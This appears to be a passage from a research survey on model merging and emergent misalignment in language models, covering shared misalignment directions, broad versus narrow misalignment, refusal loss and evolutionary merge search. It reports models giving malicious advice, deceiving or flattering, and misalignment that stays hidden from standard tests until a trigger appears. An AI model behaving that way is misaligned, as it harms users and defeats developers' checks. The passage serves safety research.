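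Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. In each of their three small Qwen models, they ranked the attention heads, which carry information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When the researchers replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original chat model's output, the misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The tests used only nine questions, but they suggest that different kinds of bad advice act partly through the same components.

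Misalignment directions do not always converge across training datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared these directions in versions of Olmo 3.1 32B trained on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

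Li and colleagues attribute much of this to format. The medical and financial examples are conversations in which someone asks for advice, whereas the insecure-code examples are requests for a program. When they rewrote the medical examples as code without changing their content, the directions for the original and rewritten versions had a similarity of only 0.46.

Zhou and Rodolà merged medical models only with financial ones, and the two fields' directions are known to be similar. Their survival figures of 83% to 96% may therefore be close to the maximum. Merging a medical model with an insecure-code model might dilute the broad misalignment of both, and testing that pair would show whether shared directions explain the result.

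The shared direction also implies that adding two misaligned adapters at full strength could make a model worse than either parent, because together they would push about twice as hard as one. These merges could not show this effect because their mixing weights always sum to 1. When Nadaf added a shared misalignment direction to the activations of an untouched chat model, misaligned answers became more common as the strength increased, and eventually more common than in a fine-tuned misaligned model.

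Training on several kinds of bad data at once may also cause more broad misalignment than merging models trained on each kind separately. Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples across four fields and got more broad misalignment than a mechanical combination of separate weight changes could explain. This result comes from one researcher and one model.

### Broad misalignment fades before narrow misalignment

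When the partner was benign, merging reduced broad misalignment faster than narrow misalignment. In the medical Qwen model with a partner weight of 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the narrow misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never significantly reversed. In most of the other cases, dilution was either too weak for a gap to appear or so strong that both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

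The ordering persisted in several checks. Changing the judge's cut-offs for alignment and coherence left between 19 and 22 significant cases, with no reversals. Zhou and Rodolà also diluted the Llama models with adapters for mathematics and for document retrieval, and again found 22 significant gaps in 28 cases and no reversals.

A partner made of random numbers had a similar effect. The table shows retention with a random partner at a mixing weight of 0.25. Zhou and Rodolà's experiments have different baselines, so these figures are comparable with each other but not with those for the benign partners.

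| Misaligned model | Broad misalignment retained | Narrow misalignment retained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen, financial | 87% | 88% |
| Llama, medical | 36% | 56% |
| Llama, financial | 60% | 68% |

A random adapter has no safety training, so a partner doesn't need to be well aligned to suppress broad misalignment. It only needs to weaken and disturb the misaligned adapter. The financial Qwen model showed almost no gap at this mixing weight because both kinds of misalignment fade later in that model.

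Different starting rates probably account for only part of the gap. A behaviour that starts out more common loses a smaller fraction of its rate when its log-odds fall by the same amount. Suppose the medical Qwen model initially gave misaligned answers to 20% of the broad questions and 40% of the medical ones. A fall in log-odds large enough to leave 10% of the broad misalignment would leave 13% of the narrow misalignment, compared with the measured 37%. To explain the whole gap, the starting rate on the medical questions would have to be about 85%.

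The evidence is narrower than the number of cases suggests. All 28 cases in the first set come from four adapters on two model families, and each score is based on eight questions. Nadaf notes that repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so 1,400 answers to eight questions carry much less information than answers to 1,400 different questions would. Zhou and Rodolà also merged only adapters. Whole-model merges also average parts of the network that these adapters never change, such as the output layer.

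### Merging without rescaling the partner

People who merge adapters don't usually match their norms first. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test without matching them. With the mathematics adapter, broad misalignment again faded faster than narrow misalignment, and the gap was significant at all five mixing weights tested. With the retrieval adapter, which had a strong aligning effect, a mixing weight of just 0.1 removed both.

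This is the most encouraging result for repairing misaligned models by merging, but misalignment scores can also fall for superficial reasons. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5 14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then fine-tuned it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and it appeared to resist further training on bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. A retrieval adapter may also change the length or style of a model's answers, so its apparent cure needs testing on other kinds of questions.

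### Is broad misalignment more stable?

An earlier paper seems to suggest the opposite. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., ICLR 2026) reports that broad misalignment is the more stable result of training on narrow harmful data. Fine-tuning normally produces a broadly misaligned model, but by adding a penalty during training, the researchers could also produce one that misbehaved only in the field covered by the data. The broadly misaligned model achieved a lower loss and was more robust to small perturbations of what it had learned.

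Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would produce less broad misalignment. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at a similar or lower training loss.

The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Soligo and colleagues compared a generally misaligned solution with a narrowly misaligned one. Zhou and Rodolà started from generally misaligned models and compared two behaviours within each. The training data contains only examples from one field, so a low training loss shows that a model has learned the narrow behaviour well. If robustness means this loss rises slowly under perturbation, the general solution can be very robust while its answers to unrelated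 questions change quickly.

Other experiments suggest that the broad and narrow behaviours are partly separable. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice but became much less misaligned outside its field. In most cases, zeroing weights identified with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. This supports the idea that different kinds of bad advice share a broad component, which a merge could weaken more than the narrow behaviour.

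The order of learning is also consistent with this. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that misalignment appeared late. In the cases where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Scaling down an adapter is loosely like reversing its training, so the behaviour that appeared last might disappear first. The comparison is only suggestive, because training doesn't follow a straight line through the weights and the experiments used different models and data.

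Li and colleagues' simpler explanation is that misalignment weakens with distance from the training examples. For 822 varied prompts, they measured each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning. The further the prompt was from the data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A question about boredom in a hospital is presumably closer to medical training data than a general question about boredom. If the misaligned tendency is weaker on the general question, a benign model can suppress it with less weight in the merge.

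### When the warning sign disappears first

Developers often notice that something is wrong with a model because it is broadly misaligned, but a merge can remove the broad misalignment while leaving some of the narrow harm. Suppose a medical Qwen model gives misaligned answers to 20% of the general questions. With 40% of a benign adapter merged in, the expected rate falls to 2%, and a test of 50 answers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no misaligned ones. More than a third of the misalignment on medical questions would remain. Someone who downloads the merged model without knowing about its medical parent would have no particular reason to test it on medical questions.

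This risk is greatest at intermediate mixing weights. At a weight of 0.1, the broad misalignment is still easy to see, and at 0.5 and above, both kinds of misalignment nearly disappear in these tests. Bad answers to ordinary requests for medical advice might persist at higher weights because those requests are even closer to the training data, but Zhou and Rodolà didn't test them.

Diluting the training data instead of the weights can hide misalignment in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 22.3%.

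In another test, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Zhou and Rodolà used very similar pairs of questions, asking the same general question inside and outside the field of the bad data.

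The causes may differ. A model trained on mixed data can learn when to misbehave because the bad examples share features that the harmless ones lack. Merging involves no training, so it offers no comparable way to learn such a rule. But in both cases, questions from the parent's field reveal misalignment that general questions can miss.

Even on general questions, a score near zero doesn't rule out other changes. Domingues and colleagues compared the standard eight questions with tests of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the standard questions but moved discrimination 18% of the way from its original rate to the worst possible rate. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers also produced a score of 0.00 and moved deception 31%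 of the way. These models were fine-tuned, not merged, but a merge that retains 1% of its parent's misalignment on the eight questions could also keep a larger share of the parent's deception or discrimination.

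## What decides which parent's behaviour prevails

The mixing weight alone does not determine which parent a merged model resembles. An uncensored parent with 40% of the weight still weakened refusals noticeably, while a misaligned parent with the same share left almost no broad misalignment. Researchers have suggested several other causes: the size of each parent's weight changes, their direction, the merging rule, and where in the network the changes lie. Each explains some results but not others. The simpler idea that merging weakens any trait only one parent has, whether refusal or misalignment, resolves much of the conflict.

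### The size of the weight changes

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two full fine-tunes of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. One had learned to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse adversarial requests. The merges gave each parent equal weight.

| Model | Grades correctly | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
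|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged model kept refusal almost intact, even though the grading parent refused practically nothing, but it lost nearly all of the grading behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to size. The refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000, and the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.011), so they didn't point in opposite directions.

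*DisTaC* gives a formula for this situation. If two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter is $\delta$ times as long as the longer, the cosine similarities of their sum with each are

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{merge}}, \tau_{\text{long}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(\tau_{\text{merge}}, \tau_{\text{short}}) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

With $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.25, the merge has a similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 with the refusing parent's task vector and only 0.20 to 0.24 with the grading parent's.

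A plain average keeps half of each parent's changes, however long the other parent's vector is, so less of the shorter vector is lost than the formula suggests. The longer vector overrides the shorter one only if both affect the same answers. They do here, because a model that refuses a request doesn't grade it. Guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.6% suggests that most answers contained no valid grade. The merged models may therefore have kept some ability to judge harm, even though the test couldn't detect it.

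To check the role of size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large weight changes about 40-fold. Grading should have recovered if size were the whole explanation, but it stayed at 10.5% in the linear merge and 0.4% in the TIES merge. Only the DARE-TIES merge improved, to 20.0%, and its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%. Refusal in the linear merge fell from 81.1% to 58.8%, but the retrained parent was also a weaker refuser, at 77.0%. The share of the refusing parent's rate that the linear merge kept therefore fell from 92% to 76%. Size seems to explain part of refusal's advantage and little of the loss of grading. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which would be a cleaner test.

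Stronger evidence that a task vector's size matters comes from image models. *DisTaC* reports merges of eight CLIP classifiers in which one had been trained at ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. Shrinking the long vector, then briefly training the shrunken model to imitate the original, brought accuracy back to 70.0% and 73.1%, respectively.

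In general, though, the length of a task vector is a poor predictor of whether its behaviour survives merging. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, trained 639 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, each of which corrected one factual error. They merged each adapter with random sets of the others and checked whether its correction survived. Survival had a correlation of only 0.10 with the length of the adapter's task vector. Among 81 adapters for other tasks, built on Mistral 7B, those that survived worst had the longest task vectors on average.

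Results from the uncensored models that Ma and colleagues merged into Qwen2.5 7B support the same conclusion. Orion's task vector was only 12% as long as that of the abliterated model they used as a reference, but the two models' merges were about equally unsafe at the same mixing weight. Another abliterated model, Josiefied v1, had a task vector 96% as long as the reference but answered only 21% of the requests even before merging, about as many as Qwen.

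### What the original model could already do

The best predictor Rahamim and colleagues found was the original model's prior knowledge. A correction survived more often if the original model already gave the right answer nearly as much probability as the wrong answer it preferred. Across the 81 task adapters, skills also survived best when the original model was already fairly good at them.

Prior ability fits the Gemma merges better than size does. Before any fine-tuning, the chat model refused 28.7% of the harmful requests but graded only 0.3% correctly, so refusal started out stronger in both runs. Prior ability can't be the only cause either. The original chat models showed neither broad nor narrow misalignment, yet broad misalignment faded faster when researchers merged in a benign model.

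A parent's confidence may also matter. The log-odds formula, applied to the parents' overall refusal rates, predicts that an equal merge of the grading and refusing parents refuses about 20% of harmful requests, far below the measured 81%. The formula could still hold for individual requests if the refusing parent was extremely confident about most of them. If one parent's log-odds of refusing a request are +10 and the other's are −5, an equal merge refuses it 92% of the time. Longer training can keep raising these log-odds after the refusal rate has stopped rising, so a large task vector may prevail partly because it makes the model more confident.

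*DisTaC* reports that label smoothing, a training technique that stops a model from becoming fully certain, left each CLIP classifier's own accuracy almost unchanged. But merging the smoothed classifiers with task arithmetic gave an average accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 70.4% without smoothing. That loss is larger than the loss from one oversized task vector. Two parents with the same refusal rate could therefore affect a merge quite differently.

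### Which changes carry the behaviour

Zhou and Rodolà tested whether misalignment depends on a few large weight changes or on many small ones. They kept either the largest changes in a misaligned adapter or the same number chosen at random, deleted the rest, and added the kept changes to the original chat model without merging in another model. The table shows how much misalignment remained.

| Changes kept | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
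|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
| Largest 25% | 74% | 86% | 57% | 80% |
| Random 75% | 48% | 67% | 36% | 59% |
| Random 50% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Random 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of the misalignment in Qwen, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the behaviour depends on the large changes, and that merging destroys it by changing the task vector's direction rather than by removing small changes.

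The comparison between the two quarters exaggerates the role of direction because they contain very different amounts of the original task vector. The amount left along the original direction equals the kept changes' share of the squared length:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \tau_i^2}{\sum_i \tau_i^2}$$

Keeping a random quarter of the changes preserves about 25% of their squared length. If the changes follow a normal distribution, keeping the largest quarter preserves about 72%, nearly the same as keeping a random 75%, so the random 75% is the fairer comparison. The largest quarter still does better, by 19 to 26 percentage points in each column, so large changes do seem to matter more than their length implies. But this advantage is much smaller than the gap between 74% and zero, and it would shrink further if the distribution had more extreme values than a normal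 one.

Randomly deleting changes also reduces misalignment about as much as diluting them does. Keeping a random 75% of the changes left 48% of Qwen's broad misalignment, and giving a benign partner a quarter of the weight left 51%. Keeping a random half of the changes left 1%, as did giving a benign partner half the weight. A benign partner may therefore act mainly by shrinking the harmful changes, regardless of what it adds.

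Narrow misalignment again survived better than broad misalignment when Zhou and Rodolà kept only random subsets of the changes. They tested five subset sizes, three times each, in both models, and the result held in all 30 cases. With 60% of the changes kept, about 30% of the narrow misalignment remained in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%. They infer that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour redundantly, so the remaining changes can compensate for the missing ones. Broad misalignment may also need a larger overall change to the model before it appears. Random deletion can't distinguish these explanations because both predict this pattern.

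### The merging rule

Zhou and Rodolà also varied the merging rule while diluting misaligned adapters with a benign one. At a partner weight of 0.1, the linear merge of Qwen kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while the TIES merge kept only 48%. Narrow misalignment fell from 85% to 66%. DARE gave results close to those of linear merging, while DARE-TIES removed nearly as much misalignment as TIES. But the choice of rule hardly mattered in the merges by Ma and colleagues.

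The main reason is probably that each of those merges added only one task vector, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve. TIES could still trim the vector, but the pruning tests show that trimming alone does little damage. Zhou and Rodolà's sweep included a rule that trims small changes and then merges linearly. At a partner weight of 0.1, this rule kept 76% of Qwen's broad misalignment, which is much closer to the result of the linear merge than to that of TIES. Most of the extra loss under TIES must therefore come from the steps that combine the two parents.

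Zhou and Rodolà describe TIES as somewhat more selective against broad misalignment. Their results could also have a simpler explanation, that TIES acts like a linear merge with more weight on the benign partner. For each TIES merge, the table shows the partner weight at which a linear merge would keep the same amount of misalignment, estimated by interpolating between their linear results.

| Partner's weight in TIES | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
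|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The broad and narrow figures match closely, which they wouldn't if TIES acted specifically on the broad behaviour. On these adapters, switching from linear merging to TIES had about the same effect as giving the benign partner another 10% of the weight.

The same mixing weight therefore doesn't give a parent the same contribution under every merging rule. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem with the scale applied to task vectors. Raising the scale under TIES quickly lengthened the merged task vector and lowered accuracy, while task arithmetic remained stable at scales from 0.1 to 1.9.

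The ranking of the rules can also reverse. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five adapters for each of three small Qwen 3.5 models. One adapter was trained on safety data and the others on mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual tasks. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that the merged models refused when each adapter was trained for the time that was best for its own task.

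| Merging rule | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 7.0% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| TIES | 20.0% | 36.0% | 53.5% |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0% | 37.5% | 53.5% |

TIES and DARE-TIES preserved the safety adapter's behaviour best, whereas they had preserved the misaligned adapters' behaviour worst. This may be because TIES helps a parent with a small share of a merge and hurts one with a large share. A simple average of five adapters keeps a fifth of every change. TIES averages only the nonzero changes with the winning sign, so if only the safety adapter made a large change to some parameter, TIES keeps all of it. The misaligned adapter in Zhou and Rodolà's merges started with up to 90% of the merge weight, so TIES could increase its influence only slightly but could reduce it a lot.

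Kozodoi and colleagues argue that TIES and DARE-TIES also preserve refusal better when the adapters train for longer. The 4B model supports this, since its TIES merge refused 68.5% of the requests after three times the usual training. But the 2B model's TIES merge refused fewer requests with longer training, falling from 36.0% to 16.5%. Long training greatly reduced refusal under simple averaging, and the 4B merge refused only 6.0% after five times the usual amount. So the right training length for a safety adapter depends on how it will be merged.

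Sign conflicts are common when a merge has several parents. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports them for 53% of the active weights in a merge of three models. In the Gemma merges, the refusing parent prevailed in 73.5% of its conflicts with the grading parent, as expected from its larger changes. Frequent conflicts don't always make the choice of merging rule important. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) reports results for two pools of Llama experts. Within each pool, the average safety scores of the linear, TIES, DARE and DARE-TIES merges differed by at most 2.5 points before the paper's correction, though scores on single tests differed by up to nine points.

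### Where safety lies in the weights

If safety occupied its own part of the network, developers could predict a merge's safety by checking whether the other parent had changed that part. Ma and colleagues looked for such a region by subtracting the weights of an abliterated model from those of the chat model it came from. In each layer, they kept the few directions that accounted for most of the difference and called them the safety subspace. A task vector's overlap with this subspace is

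$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|P\tau\|^2}{\|\tau\|^2}$$

where $P$ projects the vector onto the subspace. An overlap of 1 means that the whole task vector lies inside the subspace, and 0 means that none of it does.

The subspace affects refusals. When Ma and colleagues removed its main direction from Qwen2.5 7B, the harmful-response rate rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy in school mathematics hardly changed. Fine-tunes for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law had overlaps of about 0.001 with the subspace. The uncensored model from their main experiment had an overlap of 0.99, but this is partly because the subspace came from a model made with the same recipe, so other uncensored versions of Qwen are a better test.

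| Uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B | Overlap | Harmful-response rate before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe | 0.99 | 61% |
| Josiefied v2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Nerd-uncensored v1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied v1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Nerd-uncensored v1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Orion | 0.001 | 63% |

Overlap barely predicts how unsafe a model is. Orion's overlap is about as low as that of a mathematics fine-tune, but Orion is about as unsafe as the model with an overlap of 0.99. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals through changes outside the subspace. The fine-tune on Alpaca, the general instruction set, had an overlap of only 0.034 but still made a merge less safe.

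Ma and colleagues then removed the overlapping part of three of these task vectors before merging them at a weight of 0.6. This lowered the merge's harmful-response rate from 46% to 18% for the abliterated model with the same recipe, which is about the same as Qwen's own rate. The rate fell from 62% to 42% for Josiefied v2, and only from 47% to 45% for Orion. The subspace therefore contains one way of switching refusals off, but other training can switch them off outside it.

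Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of a separate safety region in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026). They built one set of subspaces from all the changes alignment training made to the pretrained model, and another from the changes made by training on safe answers alone. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace's main directions. Keeping these directions rather than random ones made the mathematics updates more useful and the harmful updates more harmful. Removing them from an update trained on a mixture of the two lowered both mathematical skill and harmfulness. The harmful updates also overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the alignment updates.

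The two results are less contradictory than they sound. Abliteration is a narrow edit that targets refusal, so the difference it leaves mostly concerns refusal. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the main directions of the change it makes reflect all of these behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues show that this broad subspace is not specific to safety, but a narrower one that is could still exist. Orion shows that a narrow subspace can't protect a merge from every unsafe parent.

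Safety could also be separable at the level of individual weights. Orgad and colleagues found that aligned models depend on a tiny set of weights to produce harmful answers, and that different types of harm share many of these weights. Setting them to zero greatly reduced harmful answers and did limited damage to other abilities. Orgad and colleagues chose each weight for its effect on harmful answers and on ordinary tasks, rather than looking for the directions in which training had changed the model most. That may be why they found a separation where Ponkshe and colleagues did not.

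Finding where a behaviour lies in a model doesn't guarantee that editing there will remove it. When Nadaf blocked a shared misalignment subspace in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the block. Three edits to the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the disposition.

The Gemma merges give another reason for caution about location, because they show that a merge can retain the parts of a network that a skill used without retaining the skill. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads that each parent needed for its task. In the linear merge, 82% of the heads needed only for refusal were still necessary, compared with 43% of those needed only for grading, which matches how the merge behaved. In the DARE-TIES merge, the figures were 29% for refusal and 60% for grading, yet refusal was stronger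 than in any other merge and grading had almost vanished.

### Do both refusal and misalignment simply fade?

The conflicting headlines about merging may have a common explanation. Refusal is itself a learned trait, so a parent without it can dilute it, just as a benign parent can dilute misalignment. Suppose refusal training gives a safe parent a push towards refusing of strength $r$, and harmful training gives an unsafe parent a push towards malice of strength $m$. If the unsafe parent has mixing weight $\lambda$ and neither parent has the other's trait, the merge has roughly

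$$\text{refusal} = (1-\lambda)\,r, \qquad \text{malice} = \lambda\,m$$

In an equal merge, the safe parent's refusals and the misaligned parent's malice are both half as strong, so which parent seems to prevail depends on what a researcher tests. Someone who tests harmful requests sees fewer refusals than in the safe parent and concludes that the misaligned parent made the merge unsafe, while someone who asks harmless questions sees less malice than in the misaligned parent and concludes that the safe parent corrected it.

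An older experiment on ordinary skills supports the general idea. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also taught each model a different shortcut, in which special words inserted into the text gave away the answer. The average of six models lost nearly all the shortcuts but classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models did. When two models shared one shortcut, their average kept it with only a small drop in accuracy but lost the shortcuts that only one of them had. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports a similar difference between shared and unshared knowledge in image models.

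The safety experiments mostly fit as well. Merging chat models with OpenBioLLM and MAmmoTH, which started from pretrained models, diluted refusal. Merging misaligned adapters with a benign one diluted malice, while merging two misaligned adapters preserved most of it because they shared it. In Kozodoi and colleagues' merges, one adapter in five was trained on safety data, and simple averages refused few harmful requests. To tell how much of this was dilution, we would need to know how many such requests the original Qwen models and the safety adapter refused on their own.

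The same idea might explain merges that are less safe than every parent. If several parents refuse harmful requests through weight changes they don't share, averaging weakens all of those changes. Zaman and colleagues' six shortcuts faded this way. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the seven-parent public merge.

The Gemma merges are the clearest counterexample. Only one parent refused harmful requests, so by this account an equal merge should have lost much of that behaviour. It kept 92% of the parent's refusal rate with linear merging, and 76% even when both parents had trained on the same amount of data. Grading also came from only one parent in the same merge, but just 16% of it survived. Halving a parent's contribution therefore doesn't halve the behaviour. Prior ability, confidence and size are all plausible reasons why refusal survived better.

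The explanation therefore predicts the direction of a merge's shift in behaviour more reliably than its size. A direct test would take one parent that has both lost its refusals and learned to give malicious answers, merge it with its original chat model at several mixing weights, and score each merge on harmful requests and harmless questions. If both traits weaken at the rates seen so far, a merge with equal weights should give almost no malicious answers to harmless questions but still answer many more harmful requests than the chat model does.

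## Merges chosen by automatic search

The mixing weights and the merging rule affect which parent's behaviour survives, and some developers use a search program to choose both. The program builds hundreds of merges and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen test. If the test contains no safety questions, the program does not select for safety. In one experiment, the search chose a merge that gave harmful answers to half of the unsafe prompts, although the least safe of its three parents did so for only about a third.

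### How evolutionary merging works

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, introduced the method at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, and built it from three fine-tunes of Mistral 7B: a Japanese model and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. They used DARE-TIES, which left six numbers to choose, a mixing weight and a density (the share of weight changes to keep) for each parent. The search then worked as follows:

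1. Draw a batch of settings at random around a starting guess of 0.5 for every number.
2. Build a merge from each set of settings.
3. Score each merge on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counts only if the final number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.
4. Move the guess towards the settings that scored best, and draw a new batch around it.
5. After 1,000 merges, keep the one with the highest score.

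The batch size is $4 + \lfloor 3\ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ numbers, so each batch here had nine merges. The selected merge solved 52.0% of 250 problems that the search had not used, while its parents solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. A DARE-TIES merge with commonly used settings solved 35.2%.

Steps 1 and 4 use an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). As *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) explains, it draws candidates from a multivariate normal distribution:

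$$w \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here $w$ is one set of settings, $m$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ is the overall step size and $C$ is a covariance matrix. CMA-ES also updates $C$ from the successful candidates, so it learns which numbers should change together, whereas a simpler search would vary each one independently. If more of the Japanese model helps only when the share of WizardMath falls, later batches will mostly contain candidates with both changes. The algorithm uses only the scores, so the test can measure anything that can be scored, including refusals.

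### Why a trait left out of the score is unprotected

Let $S(w)$ be the score of a merge with settings $w$, and let $T(w)$ be a trait that the test does not measure, such as the safe-answer rate. A small change $\Delta w$ in the settings changes them by about

$$\Delta S \approx \nabla S \cdot \Delta w, \qquad \Delta T \approx \nabla T \cdot \Delta w$$

The search selects changes that raise $S$, regardless of their effect on $T$. If the gradients of $S$ and $T$ point in similar directions, the trait improves along with the score. The search steadily reduces the trait if the gradients point in opposite directions, and the trait drifts at random if they are at right angles. Near the best score, $\nabla S$ is close to zero, and the settings can change a lot in some directions while barely lowering the score. Noise widens these flat regions. An accuracy of about 50% on 1,069 problems has a standard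 error of about 1.5 points, so chance can easily decide between the leading candidates.

Hammoud and colleagues made 11 merges of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, some by hand and others automatically. Accuracy on biology questions varied little, from 73.2% to 74.2%, while the safe-answer rate ranged from 79.8% to 96.1%. Two of the DARE-TIES merges had the same accuracy, 73.8%, but safe-answer rates of 80.1% and 96.1%.

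Unscored traits can also survive or improve. Akiba and colleagues tested their merge on eight other Japanese tasks and found that it beat its Japanese parent on five and did worse on three. The largest loss was on JNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where its score fell from 72.1 to 65.7. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) merged four image generators using a score based only on Japanese captions, and the result still understood English prompts well. Three of the four parents had trained mainly on English prompts, which is consistent with merges tending to keep traits their parents share. That tendency would not protect a chat model's refusals when the other parents lack them.

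Automatic search also makes it easier to include parents that nobody has checked. When Akiba and colleagues added four irrelevant models to their original three, the merge solved 48.4% of the problems, down from 50.0%. Someone could add a model with weak refusals and see hardly any change in the score. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that merges inherit their parents' limitations and that their study didn't cover alignment.

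### Searches scored on domain questions alone

Hammoud and colleagues ran evolutionary searches on the same groups of parents that they had merged by hand. The first version scored each merge by how closely it reproduced the experts' answers to questions in their own subjects. The experts generated both the questions and the answers. The second version also scored merges on unsafe questions paired with refusals. The table gives the safe-answer rates of the chosen merges, with the inherited shares calculated from those rates in brackets.

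| Parents and their safe-answer rates | Rule | Domain questions only | Domain and safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5%, MAmmoTH 64.8% | TIES | 61.6% (1.12) | 78.1% (0.50) |
| | DARE-TIES | 60.6% (1.16) | 78.3% (0.49) |
| | SLERP | 71.9% (0.73) | 77.6% (0.52) |
| Llama 3 97.9%, OpenBioLLM 48.3% | TIES | 79.8% (0.36) | 96.0% (0.04) |
| | DARE-TIES | 80.1% (0.36) | 96.1% (0.04) |
| | SLERP | 86.0% (0.24) | 90.7% (0.15) |
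| Mistral 91.6%, WizardMath 80.0%, MAmmoTH 65.0% | TIES | 49.1% (1.60) | 76.6% (0.56) |
| | DARE-TIES | 48.3% (1.63) | 81.1% (0.39) |

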